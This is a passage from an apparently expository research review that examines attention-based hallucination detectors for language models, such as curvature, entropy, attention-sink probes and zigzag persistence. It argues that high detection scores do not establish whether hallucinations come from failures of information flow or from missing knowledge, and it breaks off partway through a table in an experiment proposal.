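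In their version of the Laplacian, all entries above the main diagonal are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are simply the entries on its diagonal, so the calculation reduces to

eigenvalue for token i = average attention that token i receives − attention that token i gives itself

The average covers the token itself and every later one, and it contains little information about the routes that information takes between tokens. If two later tokens swap the amounts of attention they give to token i, the eigenvalue stays the same even though the information travels differently.

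A linear probe that used the largest eigenvalues from every head reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.89 across three open models and six sets of questions. To check their hypothesis, Binkowski and colleagues also compared eigenvalues between false and correct answers. On TriviaQA, the values differed significantly in 91 per cent of the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. But the test counted differences in either direction, so it doesn't show that false answers had the values a bottleneck would produce.

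In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025) score responses for hallucination when the prompt supplies a source text. They define the distance between two tokens as one minus the attention between them. The score is the smallest total distance that connects every response token to the prompt, either directly or through other response tokens.

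Suppose a response has two tokens. The first token has an attention weight of 0.6 on a word in the prompt, and the second has a weight of 0.7 on the first. Each distance is 1 minus the weight, so the distances are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is their sum, 0.7. If the first token's strongest attention weight on the prompt falls to 0.2, the score rises to 1.1. A higher score is meant to indicate that the response departs from its source.

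Bazarova and colleagues use a small set of labelled examples to choose at most ten heads, then average the score over those heads, adjusting for response length. In Mistral-7B, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 on news summaries to 0.96 on SQuAD. In one comparison, the same four heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in Llama-2-7B separated hallucinations from supported responses on all three datasets. Some of the selected heads are associated with copying text.

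This fits the flow account better than the eigenvalue results do, since heads that copy from the prompt should be less active when the model fails to use the prompt. They should also be less active when the source text has nothing to copy or when a stored fact overrides it, so the score doesn't identify the cause. Jalilifard and colleagues point out another weakness, that a response can have strong links to irrelevant words in the prompt.

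### Curvature, outgoingness and entropy

Jalilifard and colleagues wanted a measure that responds to bottlenecks more directly. They chose Forman-Ricci curvature, which compares one link with the other links of the two tokens it joins. With some rearrangement, their formula for the link between tokens u and v is

F(u, v) = w(u) + w(v) − w(u) · (sum over z of √(w(u,v) / w(u,z))) − w(v) · (sum over y of √(w(u,v) / w(v,y)))

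Here w(u,v) is the weight of the link, w(u) is the total weight of u's links, z runs over u's other neighbours and y over v's. The curvature is strongly negative when the link is much stronger than the other links of u and v. For example, suppose each token has three links whose weights add up to one. The curvature is −2 if all the links are equally strong, and about −15 if the shared link has a weight of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. Jalilifard and colleagues interpret low curvature as a sign that information has to pass through one link.

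A dominant link is not necessarily a fault. When a model recalls Obama's birthplace, some attention head has to pick out "Obama" from the other words, and doing this well creates one strong link with weak links beside it. Successful extraction could therefore lower the curvature too.

The curvature takes a long time to compute on long texts, so the detector itself uses two cheaper measures. The first, outgoingness, adds up the attention that the two tokens at the ends of a link give to other tokens. A token's attention weights always sum to one, so the total is informative only if it leaves out the attention each token gives itself. In that case

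outgoingness(u, v) = 2 − self-attention of u − self-attention of v

High outgoingness does not necessarily mean broad sharing of context, although Jalilifard and colleagues describe it that way. A token that gives all its attention to one earlier word has the same outgoingness as one that divides its attention among fifty.

The other measure, entropy, does respond to how widely attention is spread. For one token it is

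H = −(sum over positions j of p(j) · log₂ p(j))

where p(j) is the share of attention that goes to position j. The table shows three ways in which a token could divide its attention among five positions, with its own position last.

| Attention to the five positions | Entropy (bits) | Attention to other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.04, 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
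| 0.90, 0.04, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

In the middle row, the token attends almost entirely to itself and receives little new information. In the bottom row, it attends almost entirely to one earlier token. Both rows have the same entropy because entropy depends only on the sizes of the attention shares, not on where they go. Outgoingness separates these two rows, but it is fairly similar for the top and bottom rows, even though the token spreads its attention evenly in the top row and concentrates it in the bottom row.

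With both measures, a detector can distinguish all three patterns, but it can't determine whether any of them is a problem. The head in the bottom row could be doing exactly what recall requires if the first position holds "Obama", but it may be contributing almost nothing if that position holds a start-of-text marker.

### What the detector achieved

Jalilifard and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B. They used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which has 3,610 questions from Google searches. Each model answered at sampling temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0; a higher temperature makes word choice more random. GPT-4 labelled the answers. In a manual check of 100 prompts, 87 to 92 per cent of its labels were right, depending on the model.

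A linear probe received each head's entropy and three values summarising its distribution of outgoingness. Across the 16 combinations of model, question set and temperature, the probe's AUROC ranged from about 0.74 to 0.85. Jalilifard and colleagues compared the probe with the eigenvalue method and with EigenScore, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in the model's internal states. They report an average AUROC gain of 0.034.

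The probe did worse than one of the two competitors in three of the 16 cases, twice with Mistral and once with Qwen. Its average gain over the better competitor in each case was only about 1.3 points. Adding each head's average self-attention to the probe changed the results by less than 1.5 points, and the probe still did worse in those three cases. One would expect this if outgoingness already measures self-attention in another form.

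The probe doesn't use curvature, so none of these figures test it. Jalilifard and colleagues examined curvature separately, in the last five layers and on NQ-Open answers. The table's first three columns describe false answers relative to correct ones, and the last column gives the probe's AUROC for each model, averaged over the four settings.

| Model | Curvature | Entropy | Self-attention | Average AUROC |
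|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Lower in most heads | Higher | Lower in most heads | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B | Lower in most heads | Higher | Lower in most heads | 0.79 |
| Phi-4 | Lower mainly in the last layer | Little difference | Higher in most heads | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | Lower mainly in the last layer | Little difference | Higher in most heads | 0.78 |

The probe did best with Phi-4, where entropy differed little between false and correct answers. A probe can combine small differences across more than a thousand heads, so it can detect false answers well without a visible change in how widely the model spreads its attention.

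### Opposite patterns with the same interpretation

False answers are associated with more diffuse attention in Llama and Mistral, but with tokens attending more to themselves in Phi-4 and Qwen3. Jalilifard and colleagues interpret both patterns as impaired sharing of context. They argue that the model retrieves information from earlier tokens too vaguely when attention is diffuse, and retrieves too little of it when a token attends mostly to itself. They conclude that a correct answer requires a balance between a token's own information and that of its neighbours.

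The two patterns don't contradict each other, since a balance can fail in two directions, but almost no result could count against this interpretation. If false answers had come with sharp attention to a single earlier token, that would have fitted over-squashing, the paper's third form of impairment. The hypothesis would be testable if it specified the right balance for each model in advance. Jalilifard and colleagues also define high outgoingness as broad sharing of context, yet they interpret the higher outgoingness of false answers in Llama as a sign of impaired sharing.

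The curvature and entropy results are also hard to reconcile. According to the paper, evenly spread attention raises entropy and reduces the part of the formula that makes curvature negative. False answers in Llama have higher entropy, so they should also have higher curvature, but their curvature is lower in the last layers.

Differences in length could explain both results. A longer text gives each token more neighbours, which adds more terms to subtract from the curvature and more positions over which attention can spread. The entropy measure also contains length directly. For a whole head, it is

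H(U, V) = H(U) + H(V | U)

where H(V | U) is the average entropy of the tokens' attention and H(U) describes how the total attention is divided among the tokens that give it. If self-attention counts towards the total, every token gives out exactly one unit, so H(U) equals log₂ of the number of tokens. Doubling the length then adds one bit, even if the tokens' average entropy stays the same. Longer answers also offer more opportunities to include a false detail. Comparing false and correct answers of the same length would show how much of the difference remains.

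Missing knowledge could produce these patterns even if they don't depend on length, because a head with nothing to match may spread its attention or leave it on the current token. The unassociated errors that Cheang and colleagues identified, in which little information moved from the subject, fit this explanation.

The choice of questions makes this explanation more plausible. Jalilifard and colleagues suggest that hallucination is a failure to integrate information from the prompt, but their prompts contained a question and no text that answered it. A model could still fail to combine the question's subject with the relation, but the answer itself has to come from the weights, where it may be missing. On TruthfulQA, a model that repeats a popular misconception may also be recalling exactly what it learned.

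Jalilifard and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate impaired sharing from knowledge gaps, general uncertainty or attention sinks. They also did not intervene in the models to test whether the attention patterns cause errors. If diffuse attention causes errors in Llama, sharpening it in the relevant heads should correct some answers to questions whose facts the model demonstrably stores. If too much self-attention causes errors in Phi-4, reducing it should have the same effect.

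### Attention sinks

Attention sinks are a particular problem for these measures because sinks are a normal part of how transformers work. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even when no token is useful, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vector, the content that attention copies, is much smaller in magnitude than those of other tokens. A head can therefore attend heavily to the first token and copy very little from it.

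Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that attention sinks help the model. If every head mixed information from many tokens at every layer, the tokens' vectors would become too similar. A sink prevents this by reducing the mixing. Less movement of information can therefore be useful, and an attention graph in which most links lead to one token need not indicate damage.

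Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, nevertheless found that sinks help to detect false answers. They hypothesise that hallucinations may come from breakdowns in internal flow "rather than knowledge gaps alone", which is the weak form of the flow account. Their detector, SinkProbe, calculates for each token

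s(i) = total attention that token i receives from itself and later tokens / number of tokens after i

and passes the highest scores from every head to a linear probe. They tested it on four open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets. SinkProbe had the highest AUROC in 23 of the 28 combinations, with values between 0.76 and 0.90, but its lead was usually no more than about 1.5 per cent.

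The same paper shows that the eigenvalues from the 2025 method are nearly identical to this measure:

eigenvalue for token i = s(i) − self-attention of token i

So the numbers meant to detect bottlenecks mostly measure how strongly tokens act as sinks. Sinks also affect the distance score of Bazarova and colleagues. When a response token attends mainly to a sink at the start of the prompt, the score treats the token as closely connected to the prompt, even though it may receive almost no information from it.

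SinkProbe's most useful signals come from tokens that carry no facts. The strongest sink is nearly always in the prompt and is usually the marker that opens the text. Detection improves markedly when the probe also receives the next few sinks, which are more often in the model's answer. These are most often special markers, spaces, punctuation and words that belong to the answer's format. The probe may partly be detecting differences in how the model writes true and false answers.

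According to Binkowski and colleagues, the probe seems to rely on sinks with unusually long value vectors, which do affect the model's computation. In the middle layers, where the probe found the most useful signals, attention's output vectors also differed in length between false and correct answers. They describe this as a shift from attention grounded in the input to computation dominated by what the model learned in training.

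That description would suit a stored fact that overrides a source text, but it fits questions without a source text less well, because a model also relies on its training when it correctly says Obama was born in Honolulu. The two measures also diverged in some layers.

SinkProbe also detects wrong answers to school mathematics problems, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.85 on the GSM8K dataset. Many of these errors probably have little to do with recalling facts. SinkProbe's signal therefore seems to accompany several kinds of wrong answers, whatever their cause. Binkowski and colleagues call the signal correlational and propose testing whether changing attention sinks reduces hallucinations, but they did not run this test.

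### Loops that form and disappear

All these methods summarise the attention of each layer separately. *HalluZig* (Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey, 2026) instead tracks how the attention graph changes from one layer to the next. It averages all the heads in a layer, keeps only the strongest links and looks for loops. In the Obama prompt, three tokens form a loop if "of" attends strongly to "born" and "Obama", and "born" attends strongly to "Obama". A technique called zigzag persistence then records the layer where each loop appears and the layer where it disappears.

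Samaga and colleagues propose that stable loops reflect a concept the model has consolidated, while numerous short-lived loops may indicate circular reasoning that leads to false answers. However, information cannot circulate in these graphs, because a token never receives information from later tokens. The loop in the example consists of two routes from "Obama" to "of", one direct and one through "born". Having two routes could just as well make recall more reliable.

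The number of loops also depends on text length. A graph with n tokens and e links has at least e − n + 1 independent loops. If the method kept the strongest tenth of all links, a text of 50 tokens would have at least 73 loops and a text of 100 tokens at least 396. A classifier could therefore use the loops to estimate length, so comparing texts of equal length would be informative here too.

On FAVA, a set of passages in which people marked the errors, the best version of HalluZig reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for a simpler attention score. Its advantage was less consistent on short questions. With Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.73 on both NQ-Open and TruthfulQA, while the eigenvalue method scored 0.75 on NQ-Open and 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The main results are somewhat optimistic because they show the best of several runs with different random seeds.

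The eigenvalue method's score of 0.59 on TruthfulQA is well below the scores from other studies that used the same questions and a Llama-3.1-8B model. Binkowski and colleagues reported 0.83 in 2025 and 0.76 in 2026, and Jalilifard and colleagues obtained 0.81 and 0.78 at their two temperatures. Samaga and colleagues, who reported the 0.59, attribute the gap from the original result mainly to their labels, which put the great majority of answers in one class, and also to a different temperature. Since this one detector's scores span 24 points across studies, leads of one or two points between detectors look small.

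HalluZig reaches over 98 per cent of its final F1 score, a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms, using only the first 70 per cent of the model's layers. Samaga and colleagues suggest that hallucinations form early in the model's processing. But HalluZig analyses a finished passage, so the false statements are already in the first layer's input. Early detection may only reflect the model's response to something unusual in that passage.

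Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. On summaries written by Llama-2-7B, HalluZig had an AUROC of 0.73 using that model's own attention. When Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B processed the same summaries, using their attention instead gave AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74, respectively.

A breakdown inside Llama-2-7B can affect another model's attention only through the text Llama-2-7B generated. At least for these summaries, HalluZig therefore doesn't need any trace of the process that produced the error, and access to that process did not measurably improve its performance. Samaga and colleagues present the result as evidence that the detector works without access to the original model. The result is also the clearest sign that an unusual attention pattern can come from the false text itself rather than from the failure that produced it.

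## What detection performance can and cannot show about causes

Research on information flow often invites an argument in three steps:

1. A measure of information flow predicts which answers are hallucinations.
2. It predicts them better than rival measures do.
3. Therefore, breakdowns in information flow cause hallucinations.

*ICR Probe* illustrates the first two steps. It measures how much each part of a layer contributes to changes in the residual stream, and reports better detection than earlier methods. Jalilifard and colleagues also report both steps and lean towards the third, with reservations.

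The second step depends heavily on the test. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran the ICR Probe on responses written in advance. Its average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.95 for a plain linear probe. They point out that its developers designed it for answers that a model is generating, so this is not a fair test of the method. But if better detection were evidence of a cause, one test would support the flow account and the other would not, even though the reasons models make errors had not changed.

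The third step doesn't follow even when the first two hold.

### A signal that both accounts predict

A finding supports one account over another only if it is more likely under that account. In terms of odds,

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding if flow breakdowns cause most errors) / P(finding if knowledge gaps cause most errors)

Suppose someone considers the two accounts equally likely. If flow breakdowns cause most errors, a flow measure might have a 90 per cent chance of detecting them well. If knowledge gaps cause most errors, the chance might be 85 per cent, because attention has little to carry from a subject the model learned little about. The ratio of these chances is 1.06, so good detection raises the probability of the flow account from 50 to only 51 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will be close to 1 whenever both accounts predict weak flow in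 false answers.

Missing knowledge seems to leave a strong signal. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (2024) sorted questions by whether a model's sampled answers were all right or all wrong. Linear probes on the model's internal vectors distinguished the two groups accurately from the middle layers onwards. The all-wrong group probably included some questions whose answers the model had stored but failed to recall, so it is not a pure sample of missing knowledge.

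Detectors can also work before the model has written anything. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that a detector using only the vectors for the question beat earlier detectors in most settings. This result is compatible with the flow account, because a breakdown in recall can occur before the first word of the answer. But a detector could get the same result by recognising hard questions or obscure subjects. Cheang and colleagues could detect most of the unassociated hallucinations they studied from the subject's popularity alone.

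### Other things a detector can pick up

A test that combines easy and hard sets of questions can make a detector look better than it is. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three of them specialised in medicine, on four sets of medical questions. A linear probe on the neurons of one layer reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. These scores pool all four sets, and error rates differed greatly between them. Meditron-7B answered 74 per cent of the MedQA exam questions wrongly but only 5 per cent of the PubMedQA-artificial questions.

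A detector could therefore score well by recognising which set each question came from and predicting that set's error rate. The third column below shows the AUROC of such a detector, calculated here from the number of right and wrong answers in each set. The other figures are the probe's results.

| Model | Probe, all sets | Question set alone | Probe, MedMCQA only | Probe, MedQA only | Probe, PubMedQA-artificial only | Probe, PubMedQA-labeled only |
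|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

For PMC-LLaMA, knowing which set a question comes from predicts errors almost as well as the probe does. Within the two sets of exam questions, the probes for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are not much better than chance. The Llama probe works well within every set, so it detects a signal in that model that the mix of questions doesn't explain.

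*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with ReDeEP, the detector that separates use of the prompt from use of stored knowledge. ReDeEP's performance on RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, came largely from a spurious correlation in the data. With that correlation controlled for, ReDeEP did no better than linear probes.

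A detector can also rely on the wording of the answer. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, gave a model either the question, source text and answer or the answer alone. If a detector works by detecting that the model ignored the source, it should do badly without the source. On long questions about finance, the answer alone accounted for 80.6 per cent of the detector's performance above the baseline. The share was much smaller on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers, so the detector's reliance on wording depends on how researchers produce the false examples. Length is one possible clue, but in the data Lee and colleagues used, it predicted false responses with an AUROC of at most 0.61.

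A probe may also read which answer the model is about to give. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B simple arithmetic questions, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and made it write several lines before its verdict. At each token they calculated

δ = log P(the model continues with "yes") − log P(the model continues with "no")

The sign of δ settled on the eventual answer an average of 17 to 31 tokens before that answer appeared, and a linear probe could recover δ from the model's internal vectors. On a task that compared two sums, the model got only 84 per cent of the questions right, but its preference just before answering matched its answer every time. The preference therefore predicted what the model would write, whether or not the answer was correct.

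Such a signal can still detect errors. Suppose a model answers "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, and 60 per cent of its "yes" answers and 20 per cent of its "no" answers are wrong. A probe that detects only which answer the model is about to give would have an AUROC of 0.71 for predicting errors.

Labelling errors also distort measured detection performance. Random errors make a detector look worse: if a grader mislabels a random tenth of the answers in a balanced test, a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.82. Systematic errors can make a detector look better, because a grader that tends to mark long or unusually worded answers as false will raise the score of a probe that detects length or unusual wording. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) replaced an automatic grader that compares an answer's wording with a reference, because it can miss valid paraphrases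 and performs poorly in Arabic, and used GPT-4o to judge factual correctness instead.

### Evidence from the question and from the answer

In *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined what a probe's output depends on. They studied 12 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Their probe used the vectors at the words that give the answer, such as "Columbia" in the reply to a question about the capital of South Carolina. They then blocked attention from all later positions to the words "South Carolina" and "capital", in every layer up to the one the probe used. They called a case question-anchored if this changed the probe's output and answer-anchored if it didn't.

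A second test used correct answers but replaced the subject of each question with one from another question. The probe's verdict changed much more often in question-anchored cases. In a third test, the model processed the answer without the question, and the probe's output hardly changed in answer-anchored cases. Blocking random words of the question had little effect, so the result doesn't come from general disruption. The three tests are only partly independent, though, because each removes or changes the same information.

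Question-anchored answers were also more often correct and tended to concern popular subjects, while answer-anchored ones more often concerned rare facts. Luo and colleagues conclude that the truth signal depends on information from the question when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when the model lacks it. This fits the view that missing knowledge can change the flow of information inside a model without any component failing.

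The difference in accuracy may have a simpler cause. A probe that was never trained on vectors produced with the question blocked might classify most of them as false. The classification would then change only for answers the probe had previously classified as correct, and those answers would be more accurate and concern better-known subjects anyway. Comparing the two groups separately for correct and false answers would test this.

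In either case, the experiment intervenes on the detector's verdict after the model has written its answer, so it doesn't show what caused the answer. In the answer-anchored cases, the detector gives the same verdict with the question cut off, so its success there can't be evidence that information from the question failed to reach the answer.

The distinction produced a better detector. A second probe predicted which group an answer belonged to, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.93 in the three models reported in detail. Luo and colleagues used this prediction to adjust attention from the answer to the question during detection. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the detection AUROC from 0.70 to 0.79 on Natural Questions and from 0.89 to 0.94 on PopQA. The detector uses information flow and outperforms competing detectors, which satisfies the first two steps of the argument. But the adjustment only changes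 how the model processes an answer that has already been produced.

### One direction does not mean one cause

The signal that probes use can be very simple. Lee and colleagues studied three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three datasets, using correct and false responses that came with the data. They averaged the internal vectors for each group and took the difference:

δ = average vector for false responses − average vector for correct responses

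This δ is a direction in the model's vector space, unrelated to the "yes" and "no" score above. The table shows a classifier's average AUROC when it used different parts of the vectors.

| Information available to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.83 |
| Position along δ and four other directions | 0.89 |
| The whole vector | 0.93 |
| The whole vector, with a penalty on large weights | 0.95 |
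| Everything except position along δ | 0.50 |

A single direction thus provides most of the detection performance, and Lee and colleagues argue that many complicated detectors are unnecessary. A small neural network did no better than the linear probe with the penalty, which supports their argument.

The result in the last row follows from the arithmetic of removing δ, so it isn't evidence for a single underlying mechanism. Once δ is gone, both groups have the same average vector, and a logistic regression (the type of linear classifier used here) can't learn to separate groups with the same average. The result would be the same for any two groups, such as questions about sport and questions about films.

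Several causes can also combine into one direction. If a share p(k) of the false responses has cause k, and δ(k) is the average shift for that cause, then

δ = sum over all causes k of p(k) · δ(k)

Any mixture of causes has exactly one average shift, so finding that shift doesn't reveal how many causes there are.

The directions from different datasets had little in common, with an average cosine similarity of 0.12, compared with 0.85 for directions from two halves of TruthfulQA that covered different categories of question. Lee and colleagues suggest that different types of hallucination leave different signals, which would count against a single mechanism. But the two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing false answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of error type from the effect of dataset style. A better test would present the same type of error in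 two formats.

Reading a false statement is also different from producing one. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction from the supplied TruthfulQA responses to 817 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written itself, the AUROC was 0.48, about the same as chance, so they limit their conclusions to supplied responses. Those conclusions cannot explain why models hallucinate, because nothing went wrong inside a model that only read someone else's false answer.

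### How a high average can hide a class of errors

The mixture of causes affects the AUROC in a similar way. When a detector compares several types of error with the same set of correct answers,

overall AUROC = sum over types of (share of errors × AUROC for that type)

In LLaMA-3-8B, 84 per cent of the errors that Cheang and colleagues studied were unassociated, and a probe detected them with an AUROC of 0.93. The other 16 per cent were associated, with an AUROC of 0.69. A single detector that did equally well on each type would score

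0.84 × 0.93 + 0.16 × 0.69 = 0.89

If the detector were no better than chance on associated hallucinations, the overall score would still be 0.86. A reader who saw only that score could not tell that the detector fails on a class of errors that may have a different cause from the rest.

Small improvements are equally hard to interpret, because they could come entirely from better detection of one type of error. Raising the AUROC on the unassociated errors from 0.93 to 0.97 would increase the overall score by 0.034, the same as the average gain that Jalilifard and colleagues report for their attention measures.

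The overall score can also change when the mixture of errors changes, even if the detector stays the same. If the shares were reversed, so that 84 per cent of errors were associated, the score would fall to 0.73. Frontier models are missing fewer of the facts that researchers have tested than small models are, so their mixture of errors may well differ. If it does, a detector's score on an 8-billion-parameter model is a poor guide to its score on a frontier model, even if each type of error produces the same signal in both.

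### Reading a signal and controlling the answer

Even a signal that passes all these checks may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Vankadaru and colleagues tested this by changing the activity of the neurons that best predicted hallucinations and measuring how the answers changed. They did the same with randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

The detection results already suggested that no small group of neurons was special. In BioMistral-7B, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.808, and a probe using 500 random neurons reached 0.807. The choice of neurons mattered mainly for groups of fewer than about 50.

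Steering gave a similar result. The measured shift in output was 0.012 for the selected neurons and 0.008 for the random ones, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference just included zero. Stronger interventions did not reliably raise or lower accuracy. After correction for multiple tests, targeted steering did not differ significantly from the controls in any of the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

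Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect because the held-out questions included fewer than 50 hallucinations. The interventions also changed only one layer at a time. The results therefore don't rule out that a wider intervention would work, but they do show that an AUROC above 0.8 doesn't guarantee control over the errors. Likewise, in Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, an intervention could shift the model's preference for "yes" or "no" without reliably changing the answer it then wrote.

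Lee and colleagues report a more positive result from a small trial. Moving the vectors of Qwen2.5-7B along δ changed its accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions by 5.8 percentage points between the two extremes, a larger change than ten random directions produced. However, the direction of the effect is unclear, because they define δ as pointing from correct responses to false ones but describe adding δ as a move away from hallucination.

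If a repeat of the trial confirmed the effect, it would show that the direction influences which written answer the model is most likely to choose. It wouldn't show that information had failed to reach the right place, because an intervention could improve accuracy by making the model less likely to choose popular misconceptions, without restoring a fact lost on the way.

### Signals that survive a change of questions

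A detector that picks up the trace of a particular cause should keep working on new questions where that cause operates. Most detectors lose much of their accuracy on new questions. Dubanowska and colleagues found that all the methods they analysed were close to random on unfamiliar data. When Vankadaru and colleagues trained a probe on MedMCQA and tested it on PubMedQA-labeled, the AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.63, depending on the model.

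*CrossHallu* studied how hallucination detection transfers between languages. Alansari and colleagues tested six models on TruthfulQA in English, an Arabic translation of it, and HalluScore, a question set written for Arabic. Their detector builds on a method whose developers suspected that information moves differently through the layers when a model hallucinates. It measures how much the internal vectors and attention weights change between layers, and also uses the probabilities of the words the model considers. When the detector was trained and tested on the same dataset, its AUROC ranged from 0.57 for Phi-4-mini on HalluScore to 0.83 for Aya-23-8B on English TruthfulQA.

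Switching between English and Arabic lowered detection performance in all six models, though Alansari and colleagues conclude that the signals still transfer for most of them. Neither the drop nor the transfer establishes what causes hallucinations. The drop may come from differences in how a model represents the two languages, since Arabic words had systematically lower probabilities and the researchers had to rescale each language separately. The remaining performance may come from those probabilities, which measure confidence rather than information flow, or from questions being hard in both languages.

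Signals that help cause the answer are more reliable than merely correlated signals for predicting correctness on unfamiliar kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, studied tasks where earlier research had identified at least part of the mechanism. They located the part of a vector that carries the key information and used it to predict whether new answers were correct.

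Their best method, counterfactual simulation, would work as follows for the Obama example:

1. Using prompts that the model answers correctly, find the part of the vector that carries a person's birthplace.
2. Copy that part from the Obama prompt into several correctly answered prompts about other people.
3. Count how often the output changes to the city that the model gave for Obama.

A high count suggests the model produced the answer by its usual mechanism, so the method predicts the answer is correct. The table shows the AUROC for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RAVEL, a set of factual questions, before and after a change to the prompts.

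| Method | Same kind of prompt | Different language | Different sample questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer (best version) | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the last token of the prompt | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Probe on the part that drives the answer | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The two probes do equally well on familiar prompts, so only testing them on changed prompts shows which one relies on something the model uses. Across all five tasks, counterfactual simulation performed best in 8 of the 10 changed conditions. Huang and colleagues also found that many internal features predicted correctness on familiar prompts but very few did on changed ones, and those few tended to be the features that drove the answer.

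This makes robust prediction under changed conditions much better evidence than a high AUROC on a single dataset. But a feature can affect the answer without causing the error. Some early-layer features strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them properly whether its final answer is right or wrong. For example, a model asked where Obama was born needs to register that the question is about Obama to answer "Honolulu", but it also does this when it answers "Chicago".

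Counterfactual simulation may also miss errors that come from normal recall of a wrong association. It checks whether the usual mechanism produced the model's own answer, so a wrong birthplace such as "Chicago" could pass if the same mechanism produces correct birthplaces. The method also cannot distinguish a missing fact from a stored fact that the model failed to retrieve.

### What detection results can establish

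A detector that beats chance within a single set of questions, after controls for length, wording and popularity, shows that false and correct answers differ inside the model. This refutes any account that predicts no difference, such as the claim that a model processes associated hallucinations exactly as it does correct answers.

If the same kind of probe, trained on the same amount of data, detects one type of error much better than another, the two types leave different traces in the model's activations. This comparison is more informative than the overall detection score, but it doesn't identify the cause of either type.

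A detector's failure may be the most useful result for choosing between accounts. If every hallucination occurred because the last token paid too little attention to the subject, a measure of that attention would detect every type of error. In Cheang and colleagues' data, a probe on that attention did well on unassociated hallucinations but only slightly better than chance on associated ones. The way they sorted the errors exaggerates this difference, but the low score on associated hallucinations still counts against that single-cause explanation. Those hallucinations could involve some other breakdown, but then one mechanism would not cover all errors.

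A detector's failure is weaker evidence when there is no sign that it could have succeeded. It may have used the wrong layer or had too few examples. Researchers can test whether it could have succeeded by deliberately weakening attention to the subject in correct answers and checking that the detector detects the change.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

An experiment to distinguish between the accounts must first test whether the model stores each fact. Researchers could ask each question repeatedly, in several wordings and with the original context, as in the tests by Simhi and colleagues and Calderon and colleagues. This would separate errors where the model gives the right answer in some setting from errors where it shows no sign of storing the fact.

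The next step is to compare right and wrong answers to different wordings of the same question. If a model names Honolulu under one wording and Chicago under another, the subject's popularity and the fact itself are the same in both runs. Any internal difference must come from the wording or from the processing that led to the error. Researchers should also choose pairs with similar answer lengths and measure the signal before the model writes its first word, so that the signal can't come from the answer's text.

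If a link looks weak in the failed run, the researchers can restore it, but they have to do so without bringing in the answer. One way is to copy only the attention weights from the successful run, so that the heads at the last token attend to "Obama" as strongly as they did in that run but still read the content from the failed run. If "Honolulu" then returns, it was available at the subject and the weak link had kept it from the output. If the subject's vector never contained "Honolulu", this repair will fail. The researchers could then use a general signal averaged over many other facts, like the one Lu and colleagues used for translation, to test whether better enrichment brings the fact out.

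The researchers would then apply the same kind of repair to questions where the model shows no sign of storing the answer. There is no successful run to copy from, so the attention weights would have to come from an average over similar questions, and a fair comparison would use these average weights in both groups. Random changes of equal size would serve as a control. The effect that matters is

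effect = (R − C for stored facts) − (R − C for facts with no sign of storage)

where R is the share of errors that the repair corrects and C is the share that random changes correct. Suppose the repair corrects 30 per cent of errors about stored facts and random changes correct 5 per cent, while both correct 2 per cent of the other errors. The effect is 25 percentage points. That would be strong evidence that weak links cause about a quarter of the errors about stored facts. If the repair helped both groups equally, it would probably be producing better guesses.

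Other interventions on the same errors can help identify the remaining causes. The table shows the effect each intervention should have when one cause acts alone.

| Cause of the missing right answer | Restore the weak link to normal strength | Weaken the rival association | Strengthen the refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
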